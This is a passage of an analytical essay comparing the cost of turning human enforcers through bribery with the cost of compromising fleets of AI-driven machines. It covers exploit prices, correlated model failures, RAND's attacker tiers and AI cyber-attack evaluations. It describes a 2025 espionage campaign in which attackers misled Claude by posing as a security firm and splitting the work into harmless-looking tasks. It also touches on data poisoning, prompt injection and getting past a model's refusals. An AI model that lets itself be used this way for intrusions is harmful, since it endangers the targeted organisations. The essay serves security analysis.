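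An outsider can do much better by bribing commanders. If he pays ten commanders $100,000 each and each brings over 100 men, he gets the same 1,000 people for about $1 million. He needs to make only 20 approaches, and the chance of keeping the plan secret is 98 per cent. The plan fails if the men don't follow their commanders, though many Afghan soldiers in 2021 had little choice once their commanders had surrendered.

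### Attacking a whole fleet

Let *F* be the full cost of an attack on a fleet of *N* machines, and *q* the chance that it works. The attack turns *qN* machines on average, so the cost per machine turned is

*F*/(*qN*)

The table uses an attack that costs $5 million and has a 10 per cent chance of success. The last column gives the chance that an outsider could bribe a human force of the same size, one person at a time, without anyone exposing the plot.

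| Size of force | Cost per person turned | Cost per machine turned | Chance the bribery stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,000 | $500,000 | 82% |
| 1,000 | $3,000 | $50,000 | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | practically zero |
| 100,000 | $3,000 | $500 | practically zero |

The two costs are equal when

*N* = *F* / (*q*(*b* + *a*/*s*))

which is about 16,700 machines with these numbers. People are cheaper to turn in a smaller force, and machines are cheaper in a larger one.

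This comparison understates the cost of bribery, because the machine figure allows for failed attacks but the human figure ignores exposed plots. If exposure always wasted the whole $3 million, a plot to turn 1,000 people would cost about $22,000 per person turned, and the break-even fleet would shrink to about 2,250 machines. But that assumption overstates the cost, because the outsider would stop spending once the ruler found out, and some of the people he had already bribed might still act. With these inputs, the break-even point probably lies between 2,250 machines and the earlier figure.

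For a fleet of a given size, the average cost per machine depends only on the ratio *F*/*q*. An outsider who keeps trying would spend this amount on average to get his first success, $50 million in the example. An attack that costs $50,000 and works one time in a thousand has the same ratio, but far more people could afford to try it.

### What bribes cost in practice

The prices in earlier sections vary widely. A Taliban commander paid about $68 a man at a Kabul police station in 2021, Aldrich Ames first asked Moscow for $50,000, and a Tesla employee turned down $1 million. The illustrative $2,000 is within this range but is not an estimate of a typical bribe.

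The lowest prices are for enforcers whose government was collapsing or had already fallen. Men cost more when they expect the ruler to survive, so *b* may fall by a factor of ten or more during a crisis, just when an outsider wants to buy. The price of breaking into a machine, however, does not depend on how the war is going.

### What exploits cost

An *exploit* is a program or technique that uses a software flaw to break into a machine. A *zero-day* exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, often to governments, and some publish what they will pay.

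Exploits for phones fetch the highest prices. The broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, according to 9to5Mac. The Russian broker Operation Zero has offered up to $20 million for tools that break into iPhones and Android phones, and up to $4 million for exploits for the messaging app Telegram, The Hacker News (2026) reports. Crowdfense pays far less for flaws in the equipment at the edge of a company's network, according to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*. Makers also pay for security flaws in their products so they can fix them. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025) puts Apple's offer for an exploit that needs no click from the victim at $2 million, and complains that such programmes often pay much less than they advertise.

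These are all advertised prices, and actual sales rarely become public. One exception is the case of Peter Williams, an L3Harris executive who sold his employer's hacking tools to Operation Zero. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the terms of several of his contracts, taken from court documents. Williams agreed to sell his first exploit in 2022 for about $240,000. A December 2023 contract promised him $2 million for one tool, in line with an offer the broker had advertised three months earlier, so at least some advertised prices are real.

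In June 2025 he agreed to sell another tool for $500,000, with $300,000 up front and two later payments of $100,000 each. His contracts generally promised further payments if the code kept working, so the buyer was paying partly for how long each exploit lasted. One contract also included support at $10,000 a month.

The contracts promised Williams more than $4 million in total. In the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, a US attorney says the tools would have let Russia into "millions of digital devices". If the tools reached two million devices, the price would be about $2 each. Prosecutors had reason to stress the damage, and being able to enter a phone is much less than turning it against its owner. Still, the case shows how a fixed cost becomes small per machine when very many machines share a flaw.

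At Crowdfense's advertised prices, the illustrative $5 million for *F* would buy a very good phone exploit. Exploits against armed drones have no public price list. An attacker would also need to obtain a drone to study, write software that does something useful once inside, and find a way to deliver it, so the exploit might be a minor part of the total cost.

Breaking into a camera network could cost much less. In CNews's *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026), the Russian security company BI.ZONE put criminal-market prices at $500 to $10,000 for exploits of known flaws in web applications. Zero-days for corporate equipment start at $50,000 and can pass $100,000. A ruler who is slow to install updates may let outsiders in at the lower price.

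### Whether AI is making exploits cheaper

AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws in some software. Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security found more than 300 critical flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for building websites, for an average of about $20 per flaw, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* (2026). One of the researchers warned that the price depends heavily on how secure the code is, and volunteers without a security budget write many of these add-ons.

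Finding flaws in better-defended software is also getting cheaper. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports the cost of using a publicly available AI model to find a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. That cost fell from $43 in July to about $4 in September. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, pointed the models at a flaw it already knew about, so an attacker who didn't know where to look would probably pay more.

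The security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to help build a working exploit for Chrome in six days. It combined three flaws that Google has since fixed. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) values the exploit at $250,000. XBOW's staff are specialists, so this does not show that a beginner could do the same.

BI.ZONE said exploit prices on criminal markets were still steady in August 2026 because well-known AI tools could not yet write a complete working exploit, so attackers still had to buy from specialists. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers had seen attackers exploit only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed that year. Attackers move fast when a flaw is useful, though. An AI agent had discovered one flaw that a group was exploiting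 within four days of its disclosure.

Defenders can search for flaws with the same AI tools, which shortens the time an exploit remains usable. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) calls an exploit in heavily searched software a "half-day" because the software's maker may find and fix the flaw at any time. She works for a company that researches exploits, and she expects this risk to make the value of exploits much less certain.

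An outsider who buys an exploit months before he needs it risks the maker fixing the flaw before he can use it. If the maker has a 5 per cent chance of fixing the flaw each month, the exploit has a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year. If the monthly chance is 15 per cent, the exploit has only a 14 per cent chance of lasting that long, and the expected cost per machine of an attack planned a year ahead is nearly four times as high. An army that rarely updates its drones loses most of this protection, because the flaw remains in each machine until the fix is installed.

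There are no comparable prices for data poisoning. If 250 documents are enough, poisoning the public web has a low *F*, but probably also a very low *q*. Bribing someone inside the developer would raise both.

### The same average loss and a different worst case

Cost per machine turned is an average, and averages hide the biggest difference between people and machines. Suppose an outsider approaches all 10,000 members of a police force, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of turning. About 1,000 will turn. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically strays from the average, is

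√(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30

If 10,000 officers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being turned, the ruler can be almost certain of losing between 900 and 1,100 of them. If 10,000 machines share one model, and an attack on it has the same 10 per cent chance of success, the average loss is again 1,000, but the ruler will lose either none of the machines or all of them.

A ruler can replace 1,000 officers, but he may not survive the night his whole force stops working. An outsider who only wants informers has little use for a gamble on disabling the whole force, but one who needs every guard in the capital to stand aside may prefer it. He can also try repeatedly, and ten independent attempts at $5 million each would give him a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

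People are not really independent either. Defections can cascade, as they did in Afghanistan, and news of a defeat reaches everyone at about the same time. Suppose bad news raises each officer's chance of turning to 70 per cent one time in ten, and the chance is otherwise about 3 per cent. An average of 1,000 officers still turn, but one time in ten the ruler loses about 7,000. A human force in a crisis can therefore fail almost as completely as a fleet of machines.

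The ruler could instead divide his machines into four equal fleets that run different models and software. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling to an attack, the chance of losing at least two of the four is

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5.2%

| Force of 10,000 | Average number turned | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who decide independently | 1,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
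| People who react to the same bad news | 1,000 | 10% | practically zero |
| Machines that share one model | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Four fleets with independent flaws | 1,000 | 5.2% | 0.01% |

The last row assumes that the outsider attacks all four fleets. At $5 million per attack, he would spend $20 million, which raises his cost per machine turned from $5,000 to $20,000. If he can afford only one attack, he can't turn more than a quarter of the force.

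This protection requires the ruler to train, update and guard four systems. Small losses also become more frequent, as they do when a buyer uses several vendors. The chance that at least one of the four fleets is compromised is 34 per cent.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The 5.2 per cent figure holds only if the four fleets' flaws are independent, and flaws in separately written software often are not. Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If the teams' mistakes were independent, two programs would rarely be wrong at the same time.

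Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

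Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis all the shared faults occurred at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

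They cautioned that the result might not apply widely, because the programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded only that using several versions might help less than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

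### Shared mistakes in AI models

AI models now write much of the world's software, and they make shared mistakes too. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Using models from several companies, they obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the programs drew the wrong circle around three points, and this mistake occurred in all three languages and with different companies' agents.

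Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 tests, while a group of three that decided by majority failed 131, but some groups failed 419. Random tests rarely hit an input on which the majority fails, but an attacker can search for such inputs and may need only one. The experiment also used a single problem whose specification had been public for decades, so solutions to it may have been in the models' training data.

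Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model. Using different models therefore helped, but much less than a ruler who assumed independence would expect. If two drone makers have AI agents write their radio software, both products could contain the same security flaw.

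The models also tend to give the same wrong answers to questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A ruler who buys the best model from each of four suppliers may therefore get less variety than if he bought four less accurate models.

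Forecasting provides a way to express this as a number. If *n* forecasters' errors all have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, they are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. At 0.78, four models would be worth only 1.2. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which would have inflated the correlations.

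These measurements depend on what the researchers treat as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will fail together on hard questions even if neither has influenced the other. That matters for explaining why failures are correlated, but much less to a ruler. As Knight and Leveson wrote of their own programs, joint failures matter in operation whatever their cause.

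Ordinary mistakes are also only indirect evidence about attacks. A more direct test is to try an attack that worked on one model against another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that hostile prompts from the Gray Swan competition often worked on other models too, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) cautions that contestants who adapt a successful attack to other models can make the overlap look larger.

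None of this research measured how often armed or surveillance machines share a flaw, so this example of the four fleets is also hypothetical. Suppose each fleet still has a 10 per cent chance of falling overall, but there is a 5 per cent chance that a single attack works on all four. The chance of losing at least half the force rises only from 5.2 to 6.5 per cent, but the chance of losing all of it rises from 0.01 to 5 per cent. The outsider might also need to pay for only one attack.

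Knight and Leveson recommended against relying on chance to make programs different. They pointed to hardware designers, who look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it. A ruler with four suppliers could start by checking whether any two of them built on the same public model, used the same AI agent to write their code, or kept their signing keys with the same company.

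## Which attackers can turn human and machine forces

Turning people and turning machines require different abilities, and an outsider may have one without the other. In 2021, a Taliban committee leader could take an outpost by telephone, but he could not have put a backdoor into SolarWinds' updates, as Russian spies did in 2020. Yet in 2022, Russia could not get enough Ukrainian officials to stand aside for its army.

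### What each attacker brings

Rebels know the people they want to turn. They speak the language, can find out where a police chief's parents live, and can send an elder he has known since childhood to persuade him. They may also govern his district soon, so he has to take their threats and promises of safety seriously. These advantages let them influence nearly every term in the inequality from the first section, including *p*, his estimate of the ruler's chance of survival.

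A neighbouring state often has some of the same advantages. In Crimea, Russia shared a language with many Ukrainian servicemen and already had troops stationed near them. A power on another continent usually can't convince a colonel that it will run his town next year. It can offer him money and a new life abroad, which raises *B*, but it does little to change *p* unless it also sends an army.

Cyber powers have skilled staff, stockpiled exploits, access to suppliers and patience. The SolarWinds intruders waited more than a year before their backdoor went out to customers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) points out that a state can develop cyber capabilities once and use them many times, so each further attack costs it much less than the full price of an exploit. It cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a defector's claim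 that North Korea spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on such operations, so a poor state can become a cyber power if it makes this a priority.

These states also have reasons to hold back. Banerjee and Aarne note that a state caught attacking foreign companies risks retaliation, and that even the best-equipped states have a limited number of zero-day exploits, which they may not want to waste on a minor target.

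### RAND's five tiers

RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attacks into five tiers by the people, time and money behind them.

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some training, for several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | A criminal syndicate, a well-funded terrorist group, a disgruntled employee |
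| 4 | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million | A leading state hacking group or a foreign intelligence agency |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public research, for several years | Up to $1 billion | A top cyber power pursuing one of its highest priorities |

The strongest states can run more than 100 tier 4 operations a year, but only a handful at tier 5. RAND also estimated the chance that a single attacker from each tier would succeed with each of 38 methods. These six are among the most relevant to turning machines.

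| Method | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a known flaw in software that nobody has updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using a new flaw | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Compromising a supplier's services or equipment | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an insider | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
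| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Digital access to an isolated network | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

The percentages are rounded expert judgements about stealing a model's weights from an ordinary technology company. Success means only that the method brings the attacker closer to the weights. A military target would usually be harder, and taking command of a fleet requires more than copying a file.

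RAND left out data poisoning and most prompt injection, but the evidence in earlier sections suggests which tiers they belong in. A tier 1 attacker can post poisoned documents on the web, send a hostile prompt to an agent that reads public messages, or build a wooden decoy. A printed patch takes more skill and a copy of a similar model, which puts it at about tier 2. Poisoning a developer's private training data probably requires at least tier 3, because the attacker needs an insider. State groups in tier 4 or 5 compromised the SolarWinds build and stole Microsoft's signing key. The head of an AI project can do much of this without breaking in.

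An attack on a fleet may require several of these methods in a row. Suppose an attacker must compromise a supplier, find a new flaw and get into an isolated network, and the three steps are independent. Using the middle of each range, the chance of completing all three is 0.1 per cent for a tier 1 attacker, about 1 per cent for tier 2, 15 per cent for tier 3, 24 per cent for tier 4 and 57 per cent for tier 5. These figures are probably too high for a military network, but they show how large the gap between a lone hacker and a major state can be.

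RAND's tiers are a poor guide to which attackers can turn people. The elders who persuaded seven outposts in Laghman to surrender would rank in tier 1, where RAND puts the chance of a successful bribe at no more than 20 per cent. The scale measures money, staff and technical skill, but leaves out kinship and whether an army has already surrounded the post.

States with strong cyber capabilities also need people. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five tiers to the theft of AI companies' research ideas. The paper's experts were most worried about spies and careless staff, and thought that even tier 1 attackers could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

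### Whether automation favours a few states

Suppose a ruler replaces most of his provincial police with cameras and drones that 300 technicians run from the capital. A rebel in a remote valley no longer has a police chief to win over, and news of his victories has no effect on the machines. He probably can't find a new flaw in their software either. But a distant cyber power that could never have approached 10,000 police officers can look for one flaw that all the machines share. According to this argument, automation causes local rivals to lose the ability to turn enforcers and a few advanced states to gain it.

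Some of the largest intrusions described so far fit the argument. Russia was behind the SolarWinds operation, hackers linked to China used Microsoft's key, and Israel watched Tehran through Iran's cameras. But small groups have also turned a state's machines. The militants in Iraq recorded Predator video with a program that cost about $26, which worked because the drones sent the video unencrypted. In 2021 the Cyber Partisans, a small group of volunteers opposed to the government of Belarus, broke into its interior ministry's systems and published recordings from the ministry's phone taps and video from police drones. Former police officers who had left the service in protest helped them turn these systems.

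In all these cases, the attackers got information from the machines. There is no well-documented public case of anyone, rebel or state, taking command of a government's whole fleet of armed machines. The claim that advanced states would have an advantage in redirecting a fleet is therefore an inference from how difficult the attack would be.

### How quickly attack skills spread

AI could erode states' advantage by giving small groups skills that used to require a large staff. Banerjee and Aarne think AI may let many moderately skilled attackers pose threats that once required a state's resources, even if each attack is less sophisticated.

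The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures these skills by how long a task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives its November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, which it revised to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the revised rate, the tasks would be nearly six times as long after a year. The estimates are based on an 80 per cent success rate and a limit on how much text the model can process, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

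In April 2026 two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, and GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos then completed all of AISI's attack simulations.

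These are closed models, which run on servers their developers control, so the developers can watch for misuse and block users. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an *open-weight* model. Its developer can't take it back, and a user can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The lag between the best closed and open models therefore affects how long a small group must wait to use the same skills without supervision.

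AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

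AISI also tested them on a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practicing attacks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on this network of about 20 computers. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even when it came out.

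However, a full attempt on the range with V4-Pro cost only about $1.19 at its developer's advertised price, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for the closed models from Anthropic. RAND's tier 1 attacker could make 840 attempts with V4-Pro for $1,000, or 11 with the Anthropic models. But hundreds of attempts are little use if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this simply by asking again.

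If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long. That is a modest disadvantage for an attacker who can wait. But AISI warned that its result cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the jump of April 2026. With the same lag, they would match it between August and November.

A later test suggests that the hardest skills may spread more slowly. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 scored far lower and could not complete the most difficult stages, although it did better than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it helping with attacks.

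States and large companies that can use the best closed models therefore still seem to have an advantage in writing exploits. That advantage may last only months for any given skill, but a state can also have its experts use an older model and do the parts the model cannot.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that it was helping a security firm test defences, and broke the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group broke into a few of its targets. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining did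 not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Several security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others confirm the attack, such as the addresses the attackers used. Critics also asked how anyone could measure 90 per cent of a hacking campaign, and noted that the group had relied mostly on ordinary public tools. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing its model was capable and its monitoring effective.

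The basic account is plausible, because Anthropic could read the group's conversations with Claude. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is much less certain. Even if the estimate is right, the campaign is weak evidence that AI enables new attackers, since the group already had state backing and Claude may mainly have saved it labour. An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, provides better evidence. It describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That case also relies on the company's own account, and none of the victims' systems was an isolated military network.

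### From a test range to a military network

On AISI's range, the model starts inside the network. The designers have planted flaws for it to find, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real attack, one alarm can end the operation and reveal the exploit.

A model also has less information about military equipment than about office networks. The equipment's radio links and control software may have no public documentation, so the attacker has to get hold of a machine or its code before he can look for flaws. If he finds one, he still has to reach the fleet. An AI agent usually runs on distant servers and sends its commands over the internet, so it cannot reach machines on an isolated network. The attacker must smuggle in either a program that can work alone, as the makers of Stuxnet did in Iran, or a computer powerful enough to run the model.

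In the three-step example, if AI raised a tier 3 attacker's chance of finding a new flaw from 70 to 90 per cent, his chance of completing all three steps would rise only from 15 to 19 per cent. He would gain more from anything that got him into the isolated network, such as a technician willing to plug in a device. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

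AI also helps the defenders. They have the source code, can look for flaws before they release the software, and don't need to turn a flaw into a working exploit before they fix it. Those with access to the best closed models can start months before attackers get an equally capable open model. But this head start is useful only if the fixes reach the machines. If open models trail closed ones by five months and a country's drones receive updates once a year, attackers may have up to seven months to use a flaw that the maker has already fixed. A country that cannot get the best closed models may have no head start.

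### What a rebel can still do

A rebel who can't find a new flaw can still capture machines. In 2022 German security researchers reported buying an American military fingerprint and iris scanner on eBay for $68. Its memory card held the names, photographs and biometric data of 2,632 people, most from Afghanistan and Iraq. Soldiers had last used it near Kandahar in 2012. A rebel who captures such a device may get a list of informants without hacking. If all the machines in a fleet share a key, as the Unitree robots did, taking one apart could also let him into the rest.

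A rebel can also jam a drone's radio link, which may neutralise the drone while it stays within the transmitter's limited range. Transmitting gives away the rebel's position, however, and jamming does not affect the controls of a drone that receives its commands through a fibre-optic cable. A drone with software that steers it for the last stretch of its flight can also continue an attack after the link fails.

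The rebel can also bribe or threaten the people who run the machines. If each of the ruler's 300 technicians has an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting an offer, the chance that at least one would accept is 95 per cent. The rebel doesn't know which one, and most of those he approaches could report him. But he may be able to reach technicians through their relatives, as the Taliban in Faryab reached a policeman through family at the other end of the country. Some technicians control far more than any policeman did, unless the ruler requires a second person to approve their actions.

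A rebel with money can buy access instead. Criminals sell working logins for the networks of companies and public agencies, often for a few thousand dollars or less. A rebel is more likely to be able to buy access to a city's camera network than to an isolated military network. Banerjee and Aarne do not expect criminals to subvert AI models often, because it brings little profit, but a rebel or a state could pay them to.

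The ruler would be in most danger from a rebel group with a foreign patron. The patron could supply the exploit, and the rebels could find a technician to plug it in. The rebels would also have fighters nearby to attack during the hours when the machines were down. A distant state may have no such fighters, and it would gain little by disabling a palace's guard robots if nobody was ready to enter.

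### Which rulers are most exposed

Automation therefore suits some rulers much better than others. A ruler whose main enemies are poor rebels in the provinces may gain a lot by replacing scattered garrisons, which the rebels could besiege and contact by phone. Keeping the garrisons may be better against a cyber power, which would have to approach the officers one at a time. Automation can protect a state from its neighbours' bribes but also expose it to attack by a power thousands of kilometres away.

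A weak state that imports its machines may be the most exposed. It usually cannot inspect the code, has few engineers who would notice an intrusion, and must wait for a foreign supplier to repair faults. The supplier's government also has leverage over it. Other countries may have bought the same model of drone, so an attacker can get one elsewhere, practise the attack on it in private, and use the same flaw against every buyer. If the state pays its remaining guards and technicians badly, its neighbours can still bribe them.

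Such a state's best protection may be its unimportance, since few cyber powers will use a scarce exploit against it. That protection will weaken if AI makes exploits cheap enough to use on minor targets, or if the ruler's local enemies find a patron.

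## Repair after compromise: purges, rollback and retraining

A state that discovers an outsider has turned some of its enforcers has to repair its forces while its enemies are still active. The steps are much the same for people and machines.

| Step | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A leak, a failed operation, a defector's tip | Odd behaviour, an alert, a warning from the maker |
| Find the extent | Interviews, bank and phone records | Logs, hashes, scans of the weights |
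| Contain | Suspensions, arrests, new codes | Revoked keys, a fleet cut off from the network |
| Remove | Dismissals and trials | Rollback, or changes to the weights |
| Replace | Promotions and recruits | A clean version or a retrained model |
| Restore trust | Years of service without incident | Tests, which may miss a trigger |

### Ukraine's security service in 2022

On 17 July 2022, nearly five months into the Russian invasion, President Zelensky removed the prosecutor general and Ivan Bakanov, the head of Ukraine's security service (SBU). In an address that evening, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Array of crimes against national security of prosecutor's office, SBU officers*, he said that investigators had opened 651 treason and collaboration cases against staff of law enforcement agencies and had notified suspects in 198 of them. He also said that more than 60 SBU and prosecution staff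 had stayed in occupied territory and were working against Ukraine.

These figures are a poor count of hidden agents. Babel's *More than 500 cases of treason have been investigated in Ukraine* reports that most of the cases were in Luhansk, Donetsk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, the provinces where Russia held the most territory, and that 111 suspects were on the wanted list. Many of the suspects had probably given themselves away by staying in occupied territory, and a mole still working in Kyiv is much harder to notice.

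In his decree, Zelensky accused Bakanov of neglecting his duties and causing loss of life, but not of treason, according to Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky fires prosecutor general, security service chief*. Bakanov was the president's childhood friend, so Zelensky was hardly removing a rival. The day before the decree, investigators had arrested Oleg Kulinich, the SBU general accused of suppressing intelligence about the attack from Crimea. Zelensky then announced that 28 more SBU officials faced dismissal for poor results.

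The later results were mixed. In June 2025 the SBU attacked several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia, after keeping the plan secret for about 18 months. But in February 2025 it had arrested Dmytro Kozyura, chief of staff of its own counter-terrorism centre, and said that Russia's FSB had recruited him in 2018. If the accusation is true, he went undetected for more than two years after the removals of 2022.

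In July 2025 the SBU and prosecutors also raided Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau, which was investigating people close to the president, and accused some of its staff of links to Russia. The next day parliament put the bureau under the prosecutor general's control, then restored its independence nine days later after street protests. Some of the accusations may have been sound, but a real spy case would not have required changing who controlled the bureau.

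### Stalin's officers and Xi's generals

Counterintelligence investigators usually start with a leak and then examine the people who had access to the leaked information, whereas a ruler removing rivals decides whom to remove before looking for evidence.

In June 1937 a secret Soviet court convicted Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders of conspiring with Germany, largely on confessions that interrogators had obtained by torture. All eight were shot. Four of the eight officers who had judged them were shot the following year. The Red Army dismissed about 35,000 officers in 1937 and 1938, and lost three of its five marshals and 13 of its 15 army commanders. By 1940 it had taken back roughly a third of the dismissed officers. One was Konstantin Rokossovsky, who was released from prison and became one of the best Soviet commanders of the Second World War. The Soviet authorities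 exonerated Tukhachevsky in 1957.

The Red Army then fought badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, with about 127,000 dead and missing compared with about 26,000 for Finland. The purge explains only part of this, because the army grew about threefold between 1938 and mid-1941 and would have been short of experienced officers anyway. The damage was probably worst at the top, since an army needs decades to produce a senior commander.

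China usually purges officers on charges of corruption. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into the commission's senior vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. By then, of the seven men on the commission in late 2022, only Xi Jinping and the general in charge of discipline had not been removed or put under investigation.

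Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this is counterintelligence. The army's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of undermining Xi's authority over the military. The Wall Street Journal reported an allegation, not mentioned in the ministry's announcement, that Zhang had passed nuclear secrets to the United States.

Purges could make a force more or less competent. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence claims that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If that is true, removing the officers responsible may improve the force. But the Pentagon said later that year that the removals may have disrupted progress towards China's military goals for 2027. Replacing people also doesn't always solve the problem. Wang Houbin, one of the nine officers expelled in 2025, had taken over the missile force only two years earlier, after Xi removed its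 previous leaders.

### Keeping traitors and expelling the loyal

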